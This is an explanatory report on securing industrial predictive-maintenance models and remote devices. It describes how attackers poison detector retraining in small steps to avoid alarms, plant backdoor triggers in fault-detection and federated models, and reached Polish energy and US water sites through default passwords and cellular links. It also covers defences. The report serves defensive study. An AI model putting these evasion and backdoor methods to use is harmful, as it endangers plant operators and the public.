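A plant can leave readings that raise an alarm out of the retraining data, but an attacker can make changes too small to raise one. Kravchik and colleagues simulated this with recordings from the Singapore water-treatment plant. Their attacker wanted the detector to accept a false tank level later, so they moved the reported signal part of the way towards the false one, waited for the detector to retrain, and then moved it further. If a step would have raised an alarm, the attacker took a smaller one.

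The method worked for six of seven false-level attacks whether the detector examined 2, 10, 20 or 30 readings at a time, using between 1 and 39 altered stretches of data. The seventh attack needed only one or two stretches at the default alarm threshold, but with the threshold halved, it succeeded only against the detector that examined two readings at a time. The simulated attacker controlled one sensor and knew the detector's parameters and retraining schedule, which are strong assumptions. On artificial signals, the attack often needed several times as much altered data as the original training set contained. In a plant, that would give operators time to notice, and ordinary process changes might undo the attacker's progress.

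Earlier that year, two of the same researchers, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), had found in *Can't Boil This Frog* that their detector resisted all ten relevant attacks from the same plant. The later successful attacks show that a detector's resistance to one set of attacks is weak evidence that it is safe from others.

Kravchik and colleagues found that a lower alarm threshold and longer stretches of readings both made the attack harder. Longer stretches reduced the detection score by only 2% to 4%, while a threshold set too low would cause false alarms. Running two detectors together worked better still. On the artificial signals, one attack needed 8 altered stretches against a detector with a short window, 5 against one with a long window, and 62 when both ran and either could raise the alarm. To monitor a bearing as it wears, a plant could similarly combine a daily comparison with one that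 covers a year.

### Bad records in the training archive

Many plants train their models on exports from the historian instead of on the device. Somebody may forget to label a period when a machine was faulty, or an attacker may add or change records. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested 11 detectors under such conditions, again using the Singapore recordings. They corrupted the training data in three ways:

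- adding randomly chosen attack records and treating them as normal
- adding the attack records closest to the average normal record
- adding random noise to some of the normal records

The number of added or altered records equalled 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. The table shows each detector's F1 score and share of missed attacks when trained on clean data, and its largest fall in F1 under any kind and level of corruption.

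| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Attacks missed | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding 30 successive readings | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Density of nearby training readings | 0.88 | 14% | 0.66 |
| Angle-based | Angles to nearby training readings | 0.87 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one reading | 0.87 | 20% | 0.30 |
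| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.85 | 23% | 0.65 |
| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.81 | 29% | 0.07 |
| Principal component analysis | Distance from the main patterns of variation | 0.81 | 31% | 0.05 |
| Histogram | How rare each sensor value is by itself | 0.77 | 34% | 0.01 |
| Cluster-based | Distance from groups of similar readings | 0.75 | 39% | 0.18 |
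| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate a reading | 0.73 | 42% | 0.00 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from the centre of typical data | 0.73 | 32% | 0.13 |

The detectors that performed best on clean data were among the most vulnerable to corrupted training data. Adding random attack records equal to 1% of the training data cut the nearest-neighbour detector's F1 from 0.85 to about 0.34. This detector measures distance to individual training readings, so a few attack records can make similar attacks look normal. The full training pool held about 277,000 records at one-second intervals, so 1% is roughly 46 minutes of data.

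The isolation forest performed no worse with corrupted training data, but it missed 42% of attacks even with clean data. Ozbek and colleagues consider principal component analysis and the support vector machine the best compromise. A small amount of random noise had little effect on any detector, but the team tested only one noise level, and a steady bias in one sensor could do more damage.

The simulated attacker knew how the system represented readings and could alter the training data, but not the data used to set thresholds and test the result. The attacker also had recordings of real attacks. For most of the detectors, the team split the data at random, so a record the attacker added to the training data could come from the same attack as a test record, perhaps from a second earlier. The results therefore apply to an attacker who already has examples of the exact event they want to hide.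 The anomalies were cyber attacks on a water plant, so the ranking might differ for machine wear.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model. The model works normally until the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger, and then gives the output the attacker chose. A maintenance model with a backdoor could pass its acceptance tests and still report a failing machine as healthy whenever the trigger appears.

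Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a backdoor into a model that detects voltage faults in a simulated power grid with 123 connection points. A second network learned to add small triggers to "no fault" readings, which kept their correct label. The fault detector learned to associate these triggers with "no fault", so adding one to the readings from a real fault could hide the fault. *SAGE* (2026) notes that correctly labeled examples like these can pass an inspection that would catch a wrong label.

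The model's accuracy on ordinary data fell from 0.87 to 0.84, which a plant might attribute to normal variation. Jean and Kuniyilh report that the attack worked when 10% of the training data carried triggers and became more effective as that share rose. Their attacker had extensive access, including to the training data or supply chain, part of the training process and some of the grid's nodes. The attacker must also add the trigger to live readings when a fault occurs. Someone with that much access may have easier ways to hide a fault, although a backdoor can remain after the attacker loses the access used to install it.

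### Models shared between plants

Plants rarely have enough failures to train a good model alone. Federated learning lets them train one together without sharing their data. Each plant trains a copy of the model and sends its parameter changes to a server, which usually averages them:

new model = old model + sum of (*w* × plant's change)

where *w* is each plant's share of the training data. The server never receives the readings, so it cannot check whether they are genuine, and one plant's corrupted training can affect everyone's model.

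Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* with four simulated operators sharing C-MAPSS engine data. One operator was malicious and controlled its own data and training software. In 30% of its examples, it changed the latest reading of one temperature sensor to 3.5 standard deviations below average and labelled the engine healthy, with 125 cycles left.

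After ordinary averaging, the trigger made the shared model classify 94.9% of engines close to failure as "not faulty". The model's average error on normal data was 16.9 cycles, compared with 16.6 without the attack, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor. To use it, the attacker would have to falsify a failing engine's temperature reading. The researchers did not check whether such a reading was realistic, and a basic range check might catch it.

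A defence called Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its nearest neighbours in each round, reduced the attack's success rate to 6.4%. When there was no attack, however, Krum raised the error from 16.6 to 18.7 cycles. Operators who trained alone had an average error of 17.9 cycles, so the defence appears to have cancelled the benefit of sharing. Letting each operator keep its own final layers and applying Krum only to the shared part of the model cut the attack's success rate to 2.8%, with a smaller loss of accuracy. Mitra and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about Krum could probably evade it.

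In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that research often exaggerates these risks by assuming that attackers control too many participants. They tested attackers who controlled 1% to 10% of the participants, with the server choosing participants at random each round. Several attacks that looked strong under ideal conditions became unreliable or visibly damaged the model. However, these findings concern large groups of devices. If four plants all take part in every round, one compromised plant is 25% of the participants. Only three of the 14 federated-learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list offer a defence against poisoned updates.

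A server with its own trusted data can test each update before using it. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) describe a method that needs only an honest server and one honest participant in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*. They tested it on images. A maintenance group would need trusted recordings of the failures it wants to predict, and such recordings are scarce.

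Buying a pre-trained model requires similar trust in a supplier. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes how an attacker can add a backdoor to a downloaded model without its training data, and demonstrates the attack on heart-signal recordings. The attacker must then get the altered model to the customer. A digital signature can reveal that somebody changed the file after release, but not that the supplier trained the model on corrupted data. A supplier that pools its customers' readings can also spread an innocent mistake to other plants, such as one plant labelling worn pumps as healthy.

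### Controls on retraining

The simplest way to keep an adaptive model from learning wear as normal is to run a frozen reference model of the healthy machine beside it. This causes more false alarms after legitimate changes. If a new mounting raises the healthy motor's vibration from 2.0 to 3.2 mm/s, alarms based on the 30-day average stop after four days, but those based on the fixed limit of 3.0 mm/s continue until somebody approves a new reference. *Learning, fast and slow* (2025) suggests keeping benchmark data for each known operating condition and checking new data against them. This would reduce false alarms when a machine returns to a familiar speed or load, but not when it enters a new one.

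A plant can also retrain only on data that someone has confirmed. *Model-Free Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework in Multivariate Time-Series of Industrial Dynamical Systems* (2024) describes a detector that adds new data to its model of normal behaviour when an operator has labelled them as normal. The label needs to be based on a physical inspection, because a trend chart can look healthy when the readings are false or the wear is slow. If staff inspect a motor every three months, its model may be up to three months out of date. Inspecting 500 motors at half an hour each takes 250 hours.

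Even an inspection would not have stopped the fan attack, since the fan was healthy and only its readings were false. To catch the false readings, the inspector would also need to measure the vibration with a separate instrument and compare the results with the sensor's, and the attack would have to be under way during the visit. An inspection could also miss early damage inside a bearing, and the readings from that machine would then enter the training data as normal.

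Requiring approval for each new version lets staff look for such errors before the model goes into use. They can run the old and new versions on the same stored recordings, including known faults that neither version trained on. If the new version gives a known fault a lower score, retraining may have taught the model to accept it. This test is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because staff don't know which trigger to try. Requiring approval also delays useful updates, and the delay grows with the number of models. If the models for 500 sensors each retrain weekly, staff would have to approve 26,000 versions a year. In practice, software would have to do most of the checks and send only suspicious changes to a person.

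If a bad version gets through, the plant can roll back to an earlier one, but only if it has stored past versions and a record of the data behind each, which an on-device learner may not keep. The detector that Ino and colleagues attacked can update itself without storing past readings, so an investigator might be unable to see what it learned from. Slow corruption also makes it hard to choose a safe version. In the motor example, an engineer who finds the wear on day 250 would have to go back to day 0 to find a model with no wear in its training data. The restored model would not have learned eight months of legitimate changes, so its false alarms would return until staff had confirmed enough new data to retrain it.

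## How attackers reach unattended devices

An attacker needs access to a gateway before they can replay readings through it or corrupt the data it learns from. Recent attacks on energy and water sites suggest that access is often easy to get. In December 2025, attackers damaged equipment at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, mostly by logging in with default passwords. From one of the farms, they then stopped a steam turbine at a heat and power plant.

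### Why remote devices are exposed

A wind-farm substation or a remote pumping station often has no staff on site. Technicians come only for inspections and repairs, so the operating company and its suppliers manage the equipment through remote logins, which an attacker can also try. A plant may keep a controller or vibration monitor for 15 or 20 years, because replacing it can mean stopping the machine. The manufacturer may stop issuing security updates well before the plant replaces the device.

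Installers often use the same passwords at many sites. A contractor who equips dozens of substations saves time by setting up one account that lets any technician service any of them. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by one of Poland's national cyber security teams, describes this as common practice in the industry. An attacker who steals one password can get into every site the contractor has equipped. Identical network layouts carry a similar risk. After attacks on American water utilities in July 2026, the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) warned that several victims had similar setups from third parties, so a method that worked against one customer could work against others.

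Many remote sites connect through a cellular modem, which a supplier can install without laying a cable. Security Affairs' *CISA Urges Utilities to Remove Internet-Exposed PLCs After Minnesota Attacks* points out that routine network scans may miss such a modem and a contractor may never have added it to the plant's equipment list. Monitoring kits are a likely source of forgotten modems, because a supplier that brings its own connection does not need access to the plant's network.

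An intruder at the site can bypass the network defences. A fence and a locked cabinet may be the only barriers, and it can take hours for anyone to arrive after an alarm. The intruder could plug a laptop into a spare port, or remove a gateway and read its memory. Investigators of the Polish attacks examined a router's storage in a laboratory and recovered a login history. A thief might find passwords or the maintenance model in the same way.

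Small devices also have little storage, so new log entries soon overwrite old ones, and a factory reset often erases the rest. An attacker with administrator access can therefore remove much of the evidence in a few minutes.

### The attacks on Polish wind and solar farms

The attacks of 29 December 2025 came during low temperatures and snowstorms. They hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska concluded that the same group carried out all of them and that its only aim was destruction.

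The attackers targeted the substations that connect the farms to the distribution grid. A controller in each substation reports to the distribution company and carries out its remote commands. A single gateway served as both the substation's firewall and the entry point for remote maintenance. At every farm, this gateway accepted logins from the internet without multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone).

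The attackers had reset every gateway, so the investigators could not recover complete logs from any of them. Some of the gateways had run for long periods with known security flaws, and the attackers may also have reused a password from another site. Many farms had divided their networks into segments, but the gateway enforced the divisions and the attackers had administrator rights on it. They could therefore reach the devices inside, and default passwords gave them access to almost everything they damaged.

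| Device | What it does | Control that failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitachi controllers | Report to the distribution company and carry out its commands | Default account; no check on new firmware | Constant restarts |
| Mikronika controllers | The same | Default password with full rights | Deleted files, device failed |
| Protection relays, in two cases | Detect electrical faults and isolate them | Default account still active | Shut down and would not restart |
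| Operators' computers, at some farms | Display the state of the substation | Default password from installation | Damaged data |
| Serial converters | Connect equipment with serial ports to the network | Default password | Locked and unreachable |

The Hitachi controllers failed because the attackers installed corrupted firmware, the built-in software that runs a device. A digital signature lets a device check that firmware comes from the manufacturer and that nobody has altered it. The farms' controllers ran four firmware versions, and only the newest, 13.5.2.0, could check signatures. Owners had to switch this feature on, and none had. Even with it on, attackers might have bypassed the check through a known flaw, which the manufacturer fixed in version 13.7.7.

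Simpler precautions would have helped more. If the installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations for the protection relays, the default account would have been disabled automatically. Some operators' computers survived because they had a different administrator password, which the attackers tried and failed to guess.

The distribution companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation as well. Even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

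The large heat and power plant was better protected against the same kind of malware. Its security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped the malware on more than 100 computers where it had already started. Small controllers and gateways rarely have the memory or the operating system to run such software.

Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers overlapped with those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The security company ESET attributes the malware with moderate confidence to another group, Sandworm, according to *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę*. Security researchers generally link both groups to Russia.

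### From a wind farm to a heat and power plant

On the same morning, the attackers stopped a steam turbine at a smaller heat and power plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. The public learned of this only in August 2026, from CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, after an investigation that took more than three months. As far as the agency knows, this was the first real attack to enter a plant's OT network through a private cellular network.

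Such a network uses an ordinary mobile operator's masts but connects only the SIM cards of one customer, here a distribution company. Nobody can reach its devices directly from the public internet, but any device in this network could connect to any other, so one badly protected site put all the others at risk. CERT Polska surveyed organisations with similar networks and found that this setting was common in Poland. It believes the same is true in other countries.

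The distribution company required its messages to a wind farm's controller to travel over a serial link, which makes it harder to attack the company through a compromised farm. But its rules did not cover the administration page of the farm's cellular router. At one farm, that page was accessible from a part of the network behind the compromised gateway. The installer had changed the router's default password, and the investigators could not determine whether the attackers had obtained the new one or exploited a flaw.

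From 18 December, the attackers used the router to search the private network, where they found a controller at the heat and power plant with its own cellular modem. Its administration page was open to the whole private network and still had the default password. The controller could also communicate with the plant's supervisory system and the devices that ran the process, which gave the attackers a way into both.

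The attackers failed to log in to the heat and power plant's firewall, but they were already inside the network it protected. One of the usernames they tried belonged to a company that installs remote-control systems at renewable energy sites. They may have hoped the installer also used that account at the plant.

The attackers explored the plant's network for a week, including on Christmas Day, then returned at about 5:30 a.m. on 29 December. They switched three Siemens controllers into stop mode and locked them with a password, which shut down the steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water. They also disabled ten network devices and opened the settings pages of two drives that control the speed of electric motors. The investigators could not tell whether the attackers changed any settings.

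Staff began restoring the plant at about 7:30, but the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

### Telling sabotage from malfunction

Maintenance work was under way, so plant staff at first assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake and reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska knew about the attacks elsewhere that day, so it investigated the stoppage as a possible attack from the start. Without those other attacks, the plant might never have learned the real cause.

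Both the attackers and the repair work destroyed evidence:

- The attackers damaged the storage of the controller they had used to enter the plant. Staff tried a factory reset, which did not revive it, and a laboratory could recover no data.
- Staff reset the Siemens controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. This shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs, and Siemens confirmed that nobody could recover them.
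- The attackers reset the wind farm's gateway, which erased its logs too.

The attackers also reset the wind farm's cellular router, but its login history survived because the router happened to run old firmware that, unlike newer versions, kept the history through a factory reset. The investigators combined this history with records from the mobile operator and the plant's own network. They worked backwards from the stopped turbine, and first had to rule out the simpler explanation that the damaged controller had been open to the internet.

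Most unexplained stoppages are not sabotage, so the plant's first guess was reasonable, but some signs should quickly change that judgement. Suppose sabotage causes one unexplained stoppage in 1,000, and controllers with a password that nobody at the plant set are 1,000 times as common after sabotage as after an ordinary fault. Finding such a controller would then raise the chance of sabotage from 0.1% to about 50%. A contractor's mistake could stop one controller, but it would rarely lock three and make ten network devices unreachable.

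When a remote device goes silent while the machine keeps running, the usual explanation is a failed modem or a flat battery. One damaged controller at a wind farm would have looked much the same from a distance. The loss of contact with many wind farms on the same day pointed to an attack, but a company with a single site would not have had that clue.

A wrong explanation for a stoppage can also affect later maintenance. If the plant had recorded the stoppage as a contractor's error, it would probably have changed its maintenance procedures and left the cellular connection open. The attack could have entered a model's training data as a turbine fault. CERT Polska therefore asks companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks.

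Checking for sabotage can also prolong an outage. If staff had copied the logs before resetting the Siemens controllers, they would have kept the evidence, but the plant would have been down for longer in midwinter. With a copy of the logs already on another computer, they could have reset the controllers right away without losing the evidence.

### Other attacks in 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, a coordinated attack hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota (Vicens, 2026, *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*). Attackers hit more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the American water sector that month, according to *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026). Most of these systems were controllers for pumps and valves, and many were connected directly to a cellular modem with no firewall in between.

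As in Poland, the attackers changed passwords and network addresses to lock operators out. CISA reported that some communities had to boil their water and utilities had to run equipment by hand for long periods. Security Buzz's *UK Power Plant Cyberattack Comes Amid Wider OT Security Warnings* adds that the attacks caused flooding and loss of water pressure. Some intelligence officials suspected Iran, but the federal government had not confirmed this by 4 August, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

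Some attacks are harder for operators to notice than a lockout. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a federal advisory from 22 July about hackers who altered controllers' programs so that equipment could enter an unsafe condition without alerting operators. The FBI says that in the later water attacks, at least one organisation found altered programs after noticing that they differed between several of its sites. A utility with only one site would have needed a trusted copy of the program for comparison.

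A small British power generator was also offline for four days in July 2026 after a cyberattack. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a government minister confirmed the incident but did not name the site, and that nobody has published how the attackers got in. The authorities have not confirmed that Iran was responsible. The national cyber security agency is understood to have received no reports of outages from regulated power-station operators (The Irish Times, 2026). This suggests that the generator was too small to be regulated, and attacks on other small sites may also be missing from official figures.

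More attacks of this kind are likely. In August 2026, US agencies warned that hackers were looking for exposed Siemens S7 controllers, which belong to the same family as those the attackers stopped at the Polish plant. The hackers were using AI-assisted tools to write scripts that interact with the controllers. So far they had mainly explored and tested, according to a summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI.

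These cases show that attackers can reach remote industrial devices, disable them and sometimes change their programs. None of the published accounts describes an attack on a maintenance model or its vibration readings. An attacker would need long, undetected access to hide a worn bearing, and the Polish attackers had that kind of access. They changed settings on a wind-farm computer on 8 December, three weeks before the attack.

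### Flaws in monitoring and protection equipment

Equipment that measures vibration has security flaws. Bently Nevada, a Baker Hughes brand, makes some of the best-known vibration equipment for large rotating machines. Some of its products monitor a machine's condition, while others shut the machine down to protect it.

| Equipment | Main job | Weaknesses | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
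| 3701/40, 3701/44 and 3701/46 | Monitoring | Built-in password; no authentication | Update that removes the password and disables the diagnostics port |
| 60M100 | Monitoring | Built-in password; no authentication | Advice to leave the diagnostics port disconnected |
| 3500 rack | Protection | Passwords exposed over the network; old messages accepted | Security advice, no patch planned |

According to CISA's advisory *Bently Nevada ADAPT 3701/4X Series and 60M100*, the monitoring equipment's firmware contained a fixed password for the maintenance interface, so anyone who extracted the password from one device could use it on others. The devices also exchange settings and past measurements with the manufacturer's software over two protocols. Neither protocol has any authentication, according to NVD's *CVE-2022-29952* (2022), an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, so anyone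 who can reach a device over the network can use at least some of its functions. The update for the 3701 monitors removes the fixed password, but the advisory does not mention adding authentication to the protocols.

An attacker who altered a monitor's settings or files could hide a fault or fake one, but a separate protection system should still stop the machine at its limit. The 3500 rack is more worrying because it is often the protection system itself. Nozomi Networks' *Flaws in Bently Nevada 3500 Allow Attackers to Bypass Authentication* describes three flaws that the security company's researchers found in the rack's network module. The most serious allows anyone with network access to obtain both of the rack's passwords. Every authenticated request also includes an unencrypted secret key that does not expire. The rack accepts copies of old messages too, so an attacker can record a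 valid request and send it again.

According to Nozomi Networks, an attacker could, in the worst case, take full control of the rack and change its settings, which could make it measure incorrectly or stop working. A machine might then run past its safe limit or shut down for no reason. The manufacturer planned no patch, citing the limitations of an old product, so the researchers withheld the technical details. CISA's September 2023 advisory, *Baker Hughes Bently Nevada 3500*, reported no known attacks that used these flaws.

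The flaws' official severity scores do not reflect the difference between monitoring and protection. On a scale of 0 to 10, the fixed password in the monitors scores 9.1 and the worst flaw in the protection rack scores 7.5. The second score is lower because it covers only the leak of the passwords, not what an attacker could do with them. It also leaves out the machine that the rack protects. A plant that repairs flaws in order of score could leave its protection system until last.

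The same module had an earlier flaw. CISA's *GE Bently Nevada 3500/22M Improper Authorization Vulnerability* (2016) announced new firmware for the version with a USB port. Seven years later, Nozomi Networks published the three flaws it had found. A plant that buys a turbine protection system may therefore face new security flaws several times before replacing it.

A protection system can stop a machine without a network connection. Plants connect it so that engineers can change its settings remotely and monitoring software can use its vibration readings. A predictive-maintenance project may therefore be the reason a protection system is reachable from the network. Plants can avoid creating this route by taking readings from separate sensors or from one-way outputs.

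The computers that run maintenance models can also be vulnerable because of flaws in widely used software. In November 2026, Siemens was assessing whether a flaw in the Java programming platform affected Industrial Edge, its system for running software near machines, according to CERT@VDE's *Bulletins*. A site's exposure depends on its setup and hardware, so the owner of many remote gateways has to check what each one is running.

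One of the main defences for the 3500 rack is a physical key on the device, which a technician turns to select its operating mode. Nozomi Networks recommends keeping such equipment in run mode and using configuration mode only during maintenance. But technicians sometimes forget to turn the key back, and some plants leave equipment in configuration mode permanently so that they can change settings without sending anyone to the site.

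## Keeping remote devices and their models trustworthy

An unattended site may go months without a visit, so the plant needs to check remotely that each device there still runs the right software and model. As a baseline, the July 2026 guidance on edge AI from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says each device should have its own identity, load only signed software and models, report its condition, encrypt what it stores, and sit on a separate part of the network from the equipment that controls machines. The guidance gives little detail on how these measures work, and none of them alone proves that a device and its model can be trusted.

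### What each check proves

Each device proves its identity with a secret key that no other device has, ideally created inside a security chip that never releases it. To identify a gateway, a server sends it a new random number. The chip signs the number with the secret key, and the server checks the signature with a matching public key that staff registered at installation. The number changes each time, so an attacker cannot reuse an old signature. Because each device has its own key, an attacker can also no longer use one stolen password to get into dozens of sites. But a valid signature proves only that the right chip produced it. Malicious software on a genuine gateway can use the chip to sign, and a sensor that somebody has moved to a healthy pump still has a valid identity.

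Secure boot checks the software each time the device starts. The first code to run sits in memory that nobody can change after manufacture. It calculates a hash of the next program, a short number that changes if even one bit of the program changes, and checks the manufacturer's signature on that hash. If the signature is valid, the program runs and checks the next one in the same way, up to the monitoring application. A valid signature proves that the software came from whoever holds the signing key, but not that it is free of flaws. Secure boot also doesn't detect an attacker who exploits a flaw in memory without changing any file. It runs only at startup, so a gateway may go a year between checks.

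On many devices, the chain of checks ends at the application and treats the model as ordinary data. The Canadian centre advises signing models and configuration files too, and checking the signatures before loading the files. Alarm limits need the same protection because an attacker could, in the guidance's example, raise a safety alarm's trigger from 150 to 500 psi. Files that belong together should share one signature, made over a list of all their hashes. The gateway test described earlier, for example, used a model and a separate file of constants for rescaling the readings. If the developer signed each file separately, an update could combine a new model with old constants, and both signatures would still be valid.

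A valid signature proves only that the key holder approved a file. The model in that file may still contain a backdoor or have learned to treat wear as normal. Anyone who steals the signing key can sign any file, so the developer should keep the key on separate hardware and require two people to use it.

Attestation is a cryptographic report by which a device proves what software it is running. As the device starts, it measures each file before loading it and updates a protected register:

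new value = hash(old value, hash of the next file)

The register's final value depends on every file and on their order, and software that loads later cannot restore an earlier value. When the server sends a random number, the security chip signs it together with the register's value, and the server compares that value with the expected one. Attestation can therefore reveal an outdated version that secure boot would accept because its signature is still valid. The plant has to keep the list of expected values up to date. With three hardware versions, four firmware versions and five models, the list could contain 60 values.

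An attestation report covers only what the device measured about itself. According to CERT Polska, the attackers at the Polish heat and power plant probably used the controller's administration page to switch on a remote-login service that was off by default. This requires no change to the firmware, so a report on the firmware alone would have looked normal, but one that included the settings could have shown the change. No attestation report can detect a loose sensor or a tone played at an accelerometer, because the software is intact and only the readings are false.

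Encrypted storage helps protect the files on a stolen device. The security chip holds the decryption key and can be set to release it only if the startup measurements are correct, so a thief who moves the memory to another computer cannot read the files. The Canadian centre also suggests encrypting each copy of a model so that only one device can decrypt it. Encryption gives little protection while the device is running, because the software has to decrypt the model to use it. A thief who takes the whole gateway can also switch it on and let it decrypt its files. The plant could make the gateway contact a server before decrypting anything, but then a gateway that restarted during a network outage would stop monitoring.

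### What a battery-powered sensor can support

The Canadian guidance recommends several measures only "where available" or "where supported", and does not specify which of them a small sensor can handle. The table gives a rough judgement of this.

| Measure | Gateway with mains power | Small battery-powered sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identity | Yes | Yes, if the maker installs a separate key in each sensor |
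| Secure boot and signed firmware | Yes | Only if the chip supports them, so the buyer has to check |
| Attestation | At any time | When the sensor wakes, usually for the firmware and model only |
| Encrypted storage | Everything it stores | Keys and model |
| Software that detects intruders | Often | No, but the gateway can watch the sensor's messages |
| Stored logs | Several weeks | A few counters and recent errors |

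Limited battery capacity need not prevent these checks. A 3.6-volt battery of 2,400 mAh holds about 31,000 joules, or 17 joules a day over five years. A slow processor that draws 10 mA and takes half a second to check a signature uses about 0.02 joules. Receiving a 150 KB model at 10,000 bits a second at the same current takes two minutes and uses about 4.3 joules, a quarter of one day's supply. A daily attestation report of about 110 bytes fits in two 100-byte packets.

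Large downloads are harder to support. The model needs 1,500 such packets, and if 1% of them are lost, the sensor has to request about 15 again. It also needs enough memory to keep the old version until the new one has arrived and passed its checks. If the sensor can't handle this, the plant can run the model on the gateway and leave the sensor with simple firmware that rarely changes.

### Limiting what a device can reach

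The checks above can fail, so the network should also limit the damage a compromised device can do. Under IEC 62443, a series of international security standards for industrial control systems, engineers divide a plant into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security needs, and a conduit is a controlled connection between zones. In the pump example, the sensors and gateway could form one zone, the controllers another and the machinery protection system a third. For each conduit, engineers list which devices may contact which others and by what protocol, then block all other traffic.

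This fails if an attacker takes over the equipment that enforces the boundaries, as happened at the Polish wind farms. It also cannot stop false information in permitted messages, such as a made-up vibration score sent through the conduit.

Many suppliers offer "outbound-only" connections, in which the gateway contacts the cloud and the firewall refuses any connection that starts outside. The cloud's replies can still contain commands or new models, so an attacker who controls the supplier's cloud can reach the gateway. A stricter option is a data diode, which is hardware with a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so no data can come back through it.

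A diode protects the plant well but makes the device harder to manage. The gateway receives no confirmation that its messages arrived, so it has to number them and send important ones more than once. Updates need another route, such as a signed file that a technician brings to the site. A server outside the diode cannot send the random number for attestation, so it must accept reports that contain a counter instead, or a server inside the plant must run the check.

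On a private cellular network, isolation stops devices from contacting each other, so each can reach only the central server. Without it, 1,000 devices can form 499,500 pairs, any of which an attacker could use to move from one site to another. CERT Polska recommends isolation and says a plant that cannot verify the network's security should trust the network no more than the internet. It also recommends removing administration pages from the cellular side and watching for unexpected traffic. The central server remains a shared weak point because it can still reach every device.

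The maintenance model should have no way to write to a controller. A read-only account is not always enough, because some older industrial protocols have no accounts. In the basic version of the widely used Modbus protocol, any device that can request a value can also send a request to change it. A firewall that inspects Modbus commands can allow reads and block writes. It is safer still for the model to read from a copy of the historian or from its own sensors, because it then needs no connection to the controllers.

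### Updating 1,000 devices

Suppose a company has 1,000 gateways, each monitoring one pump, and wants to install a retrained model that staff have approved after testing it on stored recordings. IIoT World's *Securing AI at the Edge*, an article by an executive at a software supplier, recommends trying a new model on a small group of devices before sending it to the rest. The plan below does this in stages.

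| Stage | Gateways | What staff check |
|---|---|---|
| Test bench | One spare of each hardware version | It starts, survives a power cut during the update, and can return to the old version |
| First group | 20 that technicians can reach easily | Every gateway reports back with the expected attestation value and enough free memory |
| Second group | 200 at varied sites | Alarm rates over a week |
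| Rest of the fleet | 780, in batches | The same checks, with an automatic stop if too many fail |

If an update disables 2% of gateways, sending it to the whole fleet at once would mean about 20 repair visits. In a staged rollout, the first group has only a 33% chance of including a gateway that fails, but the chance is 98% among the next 200. Stopping the rollout at that point would limit the damage to about four gateways. Where one pump is a spare for another, their gateways should be in different groups so that a bad update does not leave both pumps unmonitored.

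Detecting a change in the alarm rate also takes a large group. With one check a day and a 1% false-alarm rate, 20 gateways produce about 1.4 false alarms a week. If the new model doubles the rate, they produce 2.8, but that increase could easily be chance. With 200 gateways, the rise is from 14 to 28, which staff should notice unless the alarms mostly come from a few machines. The rollout cannot show whether the new model misses more faults, because if a fault is present on one machine-day in 1,000, even 200 gateways would have only about 1.4 faulty machine-days in the week. Staff have to rely on the stored recordings to check for missed faults.

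Each gateway has two storage areas. It writes the new version to the spare one, checks the signature and restarts from there. If the new version fails to start or cannot reach the server within a set time, the gateway automatically rolls back to the old one. A model that runs normally but gives poor results will not trigger the automatic rollback, so staff also need to be able to order one. The IIoT World article calls for restoring the last good model within seconds, which is possible only for devices that are online.

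Rollback creates a security risk, because an attacker could use it to reinstall an old signed version with a known flaw. A device can prevent this by storing a minimum acceptable version number in memory that only allows the number to increase. But if the device raises this number as soon as an update arrives, it can no longer undo a bad update, so it should wait until the new version has worked well for a while.

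Some gateways will be offline during the rollout. If 50 of the 1,000 are out of contact for six weeks, the company should list them as not updated instead of reporting a 95% success rate. Every result should also include the model's version number, or a planner may compare scores from two different models. The Canadian centre recommends short-lived credentials, but these may expire while a gateway is offline and lock it out. The gateway can keep its permanent key only to request new credentials. When it reconnects, the server should let it reach only the update service until it has installed the current version.

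### Patching late or stopping production

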